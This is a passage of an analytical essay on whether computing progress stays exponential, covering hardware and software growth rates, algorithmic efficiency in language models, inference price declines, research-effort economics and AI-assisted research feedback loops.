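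We can learn little from these results about whether software progress was steady, either. On the new computer, the best solvers of 2003 and 2004 managed 93 formulas, one from 2008 managed 178, and the best one from 2019 managed 195. The test had only 200 formulas, which left hardly any room to improve on 178, so the small gain after 2008 isn't good evidence that progress slowed.

These tests work best when an answer is clearly right or wrong. Researchers have also used chess ratings to measure software progress, but Sherry and Thompson don't consider these strictly comparable, because ratings don't measure how much computation it takes to solve a precisely defined problem with a provably best answer.

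### Adding the growth rates

The software gain is the factor by which better code or algorithms (and, in AI, better training data) reduce the computation needed for the same result. Multiplying the physical computation by the software gain since some reference date gives what forecasters call effective compute. If H is the hardware gain and S the software gain, then

total gain = H × S

ln(total gain) = ln H + ln S

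The growth rates therefore add, so g_total = g_H + g_S, as they did when Moore split the growth of chips into contributions from larger areas, finer lines and cleverer designs.

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had contributed far more to performance than faster processors. According to Slashdot's *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law*, the council's figures showed gains over 15 years of about 1,000-fold from hardware and over 43,000-fold from algorithms. Multiplied together, these make a gain of about 43 million-fold. The growth rates, 0.46 and 0.71 a year, add up to 1.17, which means doubling every seven months. Sherry and Thompson object that the evidence came only from linear solvers, which are programs that find the best solution under a set of linear constraints. Gains this large are not typical among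 the 113 problems they studied.

Suppose instead that hardware and software each start out improving by 40% a year, a growth rate of 0.336. The table shows the product of their gains over twenty years. In cases where a growth rate shrinks, it shrinks by a tenth each year.

| Hardware | Software | Total gain after 10 years | Total gain after 20 years | Growth rate in year 20 | Doubling time in year 20 |
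|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 837 | 700,000 | 0.673 | 1.0 years |
| Shrinking rate | Steady | 259 | 16,000 | 0.382 | 1.8 years |
| No growth | Steady | 29 | 837 | 0.336 | 2.1 years |
| Shrinking rate | Shrinking rate | 80 | 369 | 0.091 | 7.6 years |

If hardware stops improving, the total still grows exponentially as long as software improves at a steady rate. But it grows at half its earlier rate, which makes the total gain over twenty years more than 800 times smaller.

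Multiplying two gains makes the total larger, but its growth still slows if both rates shrink. Growth starts at 96% a year and falls below 10% by year twenty, and the total can never pass 837.

A combined measure can also hide a slowdown in one of its parts, so finding out whether hardware is slowing requires measuring it separately. When only hardware's growth rate shrinks, it falls by 86% over the period, from 0.336 to 0.045, while the total's rate falls by just 43%. If software sped up to 87% a year by the end, the total would not slow at all. Uncertainty about software makes a hardware slowdown even harder to detect. Epoch AI's estimates of 49% a year for hardware price-performance and of software progress in image recognition give growth rates of about 0.40 and 0.92, although the two estimates come from different periods. At those rates, halving hardware's rate would lower the total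 by only 15%. The confidence interval for software's rate alone runs from 0.33 to 2.08, so nobody could detect a change of that size in the total.

Multiplying the two gains is also valid only if both apply to the whole task. If a new algorithm speeds up only part of a program, the remaining part limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. For the problems whose algorithms have barely improved, S is close to 1, and nearly all further progress has to come from code or hardware.

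Adding the growth rates gives the correct total even if one rate depends on the other, but in that case software may not be able to keep improving at the same rate once hardware stops improving. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which researchers can't explore until they have faster computers. If so, slower hardware progress would also slow software progress. If software's growth rate fell by half when hardware stopped improving, the total gain after twenty years would be 29-fold instead of 837-fold.

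Hanson predicts from this that parallel algorithms will keep improving as fast as before and serial ones will improve more slowly. His reason is that improvement has slowed for hardware that runs steps one after another, but not for parallel hardware. Exact algorithms don't fit his explanation well. Their improvement slowed after the 1970s, when processor clock speeds still had decades of rapid growth ahead, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers can devise an algorithm like Kadane's with pencil and paper and prove that it works. Hanson's explanation is more plausible for SAT solvers and neural networks, whose developers often have to run a new idea on many examples to learn whether it is an improvement.

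## Language models: software gains that need more hardware

Testing a new idea for a language model usually means training a network with it. Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, so that it predicts the next token of a text more accurately. The loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Adding parameters or training text lowers the loss but requires more computation. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

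Better software lets developers train a model to the same loss with fewer operations. Suppose reaching a certain loss took 10²⁴ operations in 2020 and 10²³ in 2023. The software gain is 10, so a run of 10²⁴ operations in 2023 is equivalent to one of 10²⁵ operations with 2020 software. This equivalent number is called the run's effective compute. Most estimates assume the gain is the same for small and large runs.

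### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula that describes the loss L of many training runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then replaced N and D with the effective values N·e^(g_N·t) and D·e^(g_D·t), which grow with time t even if the model and its training text stay the same size. Since computation is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. In their preferred version, the computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

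This can't be evidence that software improved at a constant rate, because the formula assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of the formula in which α and β changed over time or differed between types of network, so that the software gain depended on the size of the run. These versions predicted unseen models almost as well, so the data don't rule out this kind of progress.

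A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and look for later models that reach it with less computation. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used it to measure catch-up progress, meaning how fast the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, puts models on a common scale of capability and uses both methods. A 2026 Epoch AI review, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, collects these results along with one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The halving times below are calculated from the central estimates.

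| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation for the same result | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 4.6 months |
| Scher (MIRI), overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 2.8 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 3.6 months |

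The last two ranges are 80% intervals based on judgement, and the others are statistical. All the ranges lie above 1, which is good evidence of continued progress, but they are far too wide to show whether the rate is constant.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured loss, which reflects pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The later estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect some of the gain from post-training, when a pre-trained model is taught to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises usefulness.

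The data are also sparse, because few models have both a comparable score and a known amount of training computation. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that gain repeated every month, software would improve 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI derives a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year from this comparison.

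*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic problem. Ho and colleagues in effect divide the yearly fall in loss by the fall that additional data would bring. If they underestimate how much data helps, they overestimate software progress. They also assume that every laboratory has equally good software in a given year, when in fact some have better software than others and decide how much data to use after seeing how well their software works.

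If the laboratories with the best software also use the most data, the formula attributes part of the software's effect to the data, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If good software allows laboratories to use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the first case produced an estimate of 16.5% and the second 93%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. But controlled experiments put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. By a rough calculation, they therefore overstated the rate about ninefold.

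According to later researchers, Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Dividing the whole growth rate by nine would reduce that gain to threefold. But Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and experiments with old and new software suggest that this correction is too large.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

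In an experiment, researchers choose the software and the amount of computation, so the laboratories' choices can't bias the result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Modern language models are Transformers, a 2017 design that can draw directly on all the earlier tokens in its context. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary.

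The researchers first took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it. The modern method of adjusting the weights during training contributed 1.67-fold, a better way of encoding each token's position 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (a simple formula inside each layer) 1.17-fold. Different schedules for how fast the weights change made less than 5% difference.

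Together, these changes improve efficiency less than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the gains from four of them predicts a Transformer 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. For the entire step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives gains of 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, still below the predictions. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts work best together. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

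Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other studies for some improvements that their experiments left out. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might contribute a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of about 1.6. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a 76-fold gain, about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues.

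### The Transformer's growing lead

To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes. For each kind, the best loss achievable with C operations followed the curve

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training would remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more computation the LSTM needs. The ratio grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's computation. With every tenfold increase in computation, the Transformer's lead therefore grows about 2.4-fold. It was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, it reaches about 77-fold, close to the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues attributed to the same change.

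A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing computation differently between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any additional computation into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow about equally. The two methods give similar results within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but they differ more in larger runs.

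The table shows the gain over the LSTM at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains.

| Change | Gain | Share of total growth | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% | Assumed not |
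| All changes | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

Two changes account for 88% of the growth. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small improvements and errors in the exponents may explain the gap. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same software would have given a gain of only about 20-fold. Someone training small models therefore got less from a decade of new algorithms than from Moore's law, which gives 32-fold in a decade if doubling takes two years.

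The gain therefore has no single size, and its growth rate depends on the baseline. A developer might train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more computation each time but never changing the software. The software gain would appear to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but would stay at 2-fold against an ordinary Transformer. A gain measured against an old baseline can therefore grow exponentially without any new ideas.

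### Why slower growth in computation would slow software

When software gains depend on scale, a forecaster can't slow the growth of computation and leave software at its old rate. Suppose the software gain is S = k·C^b, where k covers improvements that help every run equally and b measures how strongly the rest depend on scale. Then

effective compute = C × S = k · C^(1+b)

and its growth rate is (1 + b)·g_C + g_k. Computation appears twice, once directly and once through the software it makes more effective.

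Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the gain over the LSTM grew 63% a year at the same time, b is about 0.35. Epoch measured a 49% annual improvement in chips' price-performance, so most of the growth in computation must have come from developers spending more or training for longer. If they relied on better chips alone, computation would grow 49% a year and the scale-dependent software gain 15%. The product of the two would grow 1.7-fold a year, down from 6.7-fold. If computation stopped growing, the scale-dependent gain would too, leaving only g_k.

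Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results in which the total gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold. If runs had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13, and almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

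Less computation would also make new improvements harder to find. In a small experiment, a scale-dependent idea may look unremarkable, or even worse than the method it would replace, and researchers who can't run a large experiment may drop it. Forethought adds that at a large enough scale even a badly built Transformer obviously beats an LSTM, so growing computation makes such ideas easier to recognise.

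### A long extrapolation, and the part played by data

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so Epoch AI objects that the headline result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Whether a gain depends on scale might also differ at larger scales. To test how much a small error in the exponents would matter, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations as measured. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that they dominate is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

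The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap, as Gundlach and colleagues concede. They also assume that developers followed Kaplan's recipe before Chinchilla, though for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

The study includes no experiments on data or post-training, which Epoch AI thinks produced much of the recent progress. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. Their training data differ more, because developers now filter their text heavily and add synthetic text written by other models. Models have also improved over the past year without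 much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

But some of the gain from data also needs hardware. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training computation, but somebody had to train BERT first. Estimates of software progress usually leave out the larger model's computation. Distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with much less computation, which helps explain why catch-up estimates are so high, but it doesn't by itself let them surpass the best existing model with the same computation.

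Post-training is harder to judge. Epoch's review cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training computation. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes, has probably become considerably more efficient since those models. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, but it finds no conclusive evidence.

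Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much the gains depend on scale. They treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a fixed 2-fold, but one later study estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another estimates 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grows with the size of the run. The gain from filtering data may instead shrink with scale, since one study finds that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all.

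Software would probably keep improving if training runs stopped growing, if only through better data and post-training. It would be much less likely to improve at a constant rate, because part of the past rate came from the growth of the runs themselves. Forethought points out that past rates could also mislead in the other direction. Each new scale may open up a different set of possible improvements, and nobody knows how many remain at today's scale.

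### The price of a given score

Software can also make finished models cheaper to run. Researchers can observe the prices of running models, although these also reflect hardware and profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running a model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimates how fast the price of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value at the time. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for a software engineering test was 4.7-fold a year, but it relies on so few models that the data are compatible with no fall.

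To separate the causes, they used open-weight models, which any company can download and rent out. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. Dividing the decline in these prices by the decline in hardware prices gives the software gain. Prices fell faster across all models, and the difference is a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. The factors below are calculated from their estimates.

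| Yearly factor | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Epoch's newer figure for hardware, 49% a year, would lower the software factor only slightly, to 3.1. The choice of models affects the result much more. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the price of a given score on the science questions fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware gain alone. Gundlach and colleagues explain that developers often aim for other things, such as speed or skills the benchmark doesn't test. The rate also varied with the score, at 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

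Companies also get more work out of their hardware. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Better software could explain this, but so could chips with more memory bandwidth.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, progress on the science questions was only about half as fast. Redwood Research attributes the rise in cost to longer tasks. By its estimate, on the longest tasks that current models can complete successfully half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a person, and that percentage hasn't risen as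 the tasks have grown longer.

Researchers disagree about how fast the price of a completed task is falling. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was falling 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance with any model and any amount of reasoning. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimated the average list price per token for a given level of capability. This price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models entered the market, and there was no measurable fall from January to July 2026, so a year and a half of data can't show a constant rate of decline.

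Zhu found no clear decline in the price per task. The three estimates of the yearly change, in natural logarithms, are a rise of 0.31, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and all of their intervals include zero. Epoch's 13-fold decline is a fall of 2.56 on the same scale, well outside all three intervals. But Zhu doesn't regard this as a refutation, and in the November 2026 version withdrew an earlier result on the price per task. The data include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest choice in Epoch's analysis. They also apply a single count of tokens per task, from July or August 2026, to all earlier months, so they miss any change in how many tokens a given model used. Zhu recommends counting tokens every month, which would allow a proper test.

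## The research effort that a steady rate requires

A trend line shows how fast a technology improved but not how many people worked on it. If the same percentage gain takes twice as many engineers every ten years, the line stays straight only as long as companies keep hiring at that pace.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

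growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the research effort behind Moore's law by adding up the research spending of companies that raised transistor counts, including Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. It then divides the total by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for.

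"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a steady growth rate for transistor counts of 35% a year, equivalent to doubling every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 research effort rose about 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so each doubling came to require about 18 times as many researchers, and research productivity fell by the same factor. The exponential growth of transistor counts depended on research effort that also grew exponentially, at a rate of ln 18 / 43 = 0.067 a year, doubling about every ten years.

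### The idea-production equation

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind that study, gives the general relationship in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). With a constant in front, it reads

growth rate of A = a · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip.
- R is research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers.
- a is a constant that sets the scale.
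- λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvement gets harder. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If it is above zero, every increase in A makes the next percentage gain harder.

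Call the growth rates of A and R g_A and g_R. Taking logarithms gives ln g_A = ln a + λ · ln R − β · ln A. For g_A to stay constant, the right-hand side must not change over time, so λ · g_R has to equal β · g_A. Rearranged,

g_R = (β/λ) · g_A

If β is above zero, a constant rate of improvement requires research effort to grow exponentially. For Moore's law, g_R is 0.067 and g_A is 0.35, so β is 0.19 if λ is 1. This agrees with Jones's figure of about 0.2. He puts β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole, so by this measure the difficulty of improvement has risen much more slowly for chips than for the whole economy.

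Now suppose that companies stop adding researchers. With R constant and a starting growth rate g₀, the equation has the solution

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β)

and the growth rate after t years is g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t). It falls towards zero but never reaches it, so A keeps rising and has no ceiling. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, makes the same point about a constant population, whose living standards rise without bound but ever more slowly.

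If effort instead shrinks by a constant percentage, A has a ceiling. The table uses β = 0.2, λ = 1 and a starting growth rate of 0.35. The growth rates of effort are logarithmic.

| | Effort grows at 0.07 a year | Effort stays constant | Effort falls at 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after 10 years | 33 | 14 | 9 |
| Level after 20 years | 1,097 | 80 | 24 |
| Level after 40 years | 1.2 million | 792 | 53 |
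| Growth rate after 40 years | 0.35 | 0.092 | 0.021 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 80 |

With constant research effort, the technology still improves almost 800-fold in forty years, but the doubling time lengthens from 2 years to 7.5. Keeping the doubling time at 2 years, as in the first column, takes about 16 times as many researchers by year forty as at the start.

Between these cases, effort might keep growing, but more slowly. The growth rate of A then settles at λ · g_R / β. If chip research grew at 3% a year, transistor counts would eventually double every 4.6 years, which is still exponential growth, but at 15% a year, less than half the old rate.

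The historical growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β, so these projections depend on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, β is about 0.1, and growth after twenty years of constant effort would be 0.21 instead of 0.15. Duplication makes the additional researchers less valuable, so the industry loses less growth by not hiring them.

### Are ideas really harder to find?

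The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies point out that Bloom and colleagues assume each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year with 18 times as many researchers.

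Both calculations describe the same chips and the same researchers. The objection is a good one against the word "ideas", but it does not change how many researchers it took to keep the percentage growth constant. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title, and that is the question that matters for a forecast of exponential growth.

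Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, draw a similar distinction using data on American firms. Patents per unit of research input have risen on average. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship has stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth, after allowing for patents, has declined. The data cover firms in general, and a patent can be worth a great deal or nothing, so the result is only weak evidence about chips.

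The assumption of a steady 35% matters more for computing. Imec dates the slowdown in logic density growth to about 2010, before the end of the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. Larger chips can keep the transistor count on trend after density growth slows. If density was growing at only half the old rate by 2014, research productivity measured by density had fallen 36-fold instead of 18-fold.

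The estimate could also be too high, because chip companies spend some of their research money on faster circuits, lower power use and new kinds of processor rather than on fitting in more transistors. If a growing share of spending went to these other goals, the effort devoted to transistor counts rose less than 18-fold. It would take a more detailed breakdown of company spending to tell which error is larger.

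Another argument is that the expected rate of progress determined the research effort, rather than the reverse. From the 1990s until 2016 the industry published joint roadmaps, which set out what each coming generation would require and when. A toolmaker or chipmaker that fell behind would lose customers. Companies may therefore have hired as many researchers as they needed to meet the schedule, which would make Moore's law partly self-fulfilling. Mollick's account of the steady improvement in memory chips supports this, though Tuomi rejects it.

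If the argument is right, keeping to the schedule required the 18-fold rise in effort. The steady rate would then reflect how much companies were willing to spend on research as much as how transistors can be improved. The rising effort would also explain how growth stayed so regular while the work got harder.

### More expensive factories and fewer makers

Besides research, chipmakers must pay for machines and factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and its newest type, called high-NA, costs about $400 million. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 lets the machine print lines about 40% narrower. A factory, or fab, for the most advanced chips needs many lithography machines of various types and costs on the order of $20 billion.

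Under an old rule of thumb named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a fab doubles every four years, which is growth of about 19% a year. Moore put the growth of industry revenue up to 2003 at 14% a year. At those rates, the cost of one fab as a share of the industry's revenue doubles about every 16 years, so fewer and fewer companies can afford one. More than twenty companies made leading-edge chips around 2001, and now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do.

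When there are fewer makers, they duplicate less research. But Mollick attributed part of the steady pace to competition, and with three companies left, there is little room for further consolidation. Rising costs make a constant rate harder to finance, because spending cannot outgrow the industry's revenue indefinitely. They do not stop progress, because a more expensive fab also produces more transistors.

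### AI as a source of research effort

R in the idea-production equation does not have to consist of people. If AI systems can do research, research effort could grow much faster than the number of engineers, and better AI would in turn provide more effort.

Software is the easiest place to start, because a program can test a change to other software within minutes or hours. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. The new method recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up one part of the code for training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. If software for language models improves threefold a year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress at that rate. Such savings add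 up only if the system keeps finding new ones.

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can speed up the code used to train a small language model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on optimisation problems but seldom succeed at complex debugging. Speeding up a known program suits a machine well because the running time gives an immediate, unambiguous score.

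Results from everyday work are harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of between 1.4- and 2-fold. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

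### Is the feedback strong enough?

Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could speed up progress on its own, with no growth in computation or human labour. It can if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better software

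The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The calculation assumes that both roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Models gain about 4.5 points each time computation doubles, or 6.5 points each time its natural logarithm rises by 1, and the calculation assumes that better software has the same effect. For a steady rate, each point gained must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

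The estimate of the actual gain is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. If productivity rose fourfold between the two models, each point raised it by about 9% (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). Doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by only 48%, but effort would have to double to maintain the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not strong enough to sustain itself now, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

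The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If the true productivity gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%. But if software improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

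A loop whose product is below 1 can still supply much of the effort. On the central figures, the product is 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, so with computation held fixed, AI provides a little over half the growth in effort needed for a constant rate. People and hardware have to provide the rest. If the product is above 1, growth accelerates. The loop would produce a constant exponential rate by itself only if the product were exactly 1, and nothing in the model keeps it at that value.

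A return of 1 also means that AI software depends more on growing research effort than chips do, since the return for transistor counts was about 5 (0.35/0.067). This comparison is loose because the calculation for AI counts computation as part of research effort. If research effort in AI stopped growing, including the effort AI itself supplies, the equation with β = λ = 1 implies that software's growth rate would halve within a year. After five years, software would be 6.5 times as efficient as when effort stopped growing, compared with 243 times if efficiency kept tripling every year.

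### What could hold the loop back

AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to run the AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If experiments limit progress, faster programmers mostly spend more time waiting for results. Some of the gain from new algorithms also appears only in larger training runs.

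AI may help with only some parts of the work, and the other parts would then limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall until AI could help with those parts too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone with only a short series of measurements could easily mistake a growth spurt for a lasting change of rate.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction of this kind will make progress look more linear than exponential, with more repetition and waste as companies add AI agents. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation with a different outcome. Software research is fully automated, along with 5% of the work in other sectors. Advances in one sector then help research in the others, higher output pays for more research,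 and growth becomes explosive within six years. This result assumes full automation of software research, and the estimates for 2026 are well short of that.

### Chips take longer to test and build

AI can already do parts of chip design. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a neural network could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, as well as or better than human engineers. Google has since used the method, now called AlphaChip, for several generations of its AI processors. But when researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce it, they found that a commercial tool and a much older optimisation method generally matched or beat it. Google replied that the San Diego researchers had skipped the network's preliminary training and used far less computation. It is therefore still disputed how much AlphaChip improves on the best alternatives.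 Even a perfect layout would not make the transistors smaller, though it would make better use of them.

Developing a better manufacturing process also requires physical tests. A wafer takes around three months to pass through a leading-edge fab, so engineers can run only about four full tests a year if each test depends on the result of the last. They can run many wafers side by side and simulate some steps, and AI could help them choose which tests to run. Building a new fab and installing its machines takes years.

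Suppose a new chip generation takes three years, two of which go into construction, installation and test wafers that can't be sped up. If AI did all the remaining work instantly, a new generation would arrive every two years. If each generation raised logic density by 23%, as TSMC claims A14 will, the doubling time would fall from ten years to 6.7. To get back to doubling every two years, AI would also have to find much larger gains for each generation, or ways to build and test chips faster.

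## Physical limits on computation

Physics limits how many operations a conventional chip can perform per joule of energy, so this efficiency cannot keep improving exponentially forever. Whether the limit matters for a forecast depends on how far away it is and which kinds of computer it applies to.

### The cost of erasing a bit

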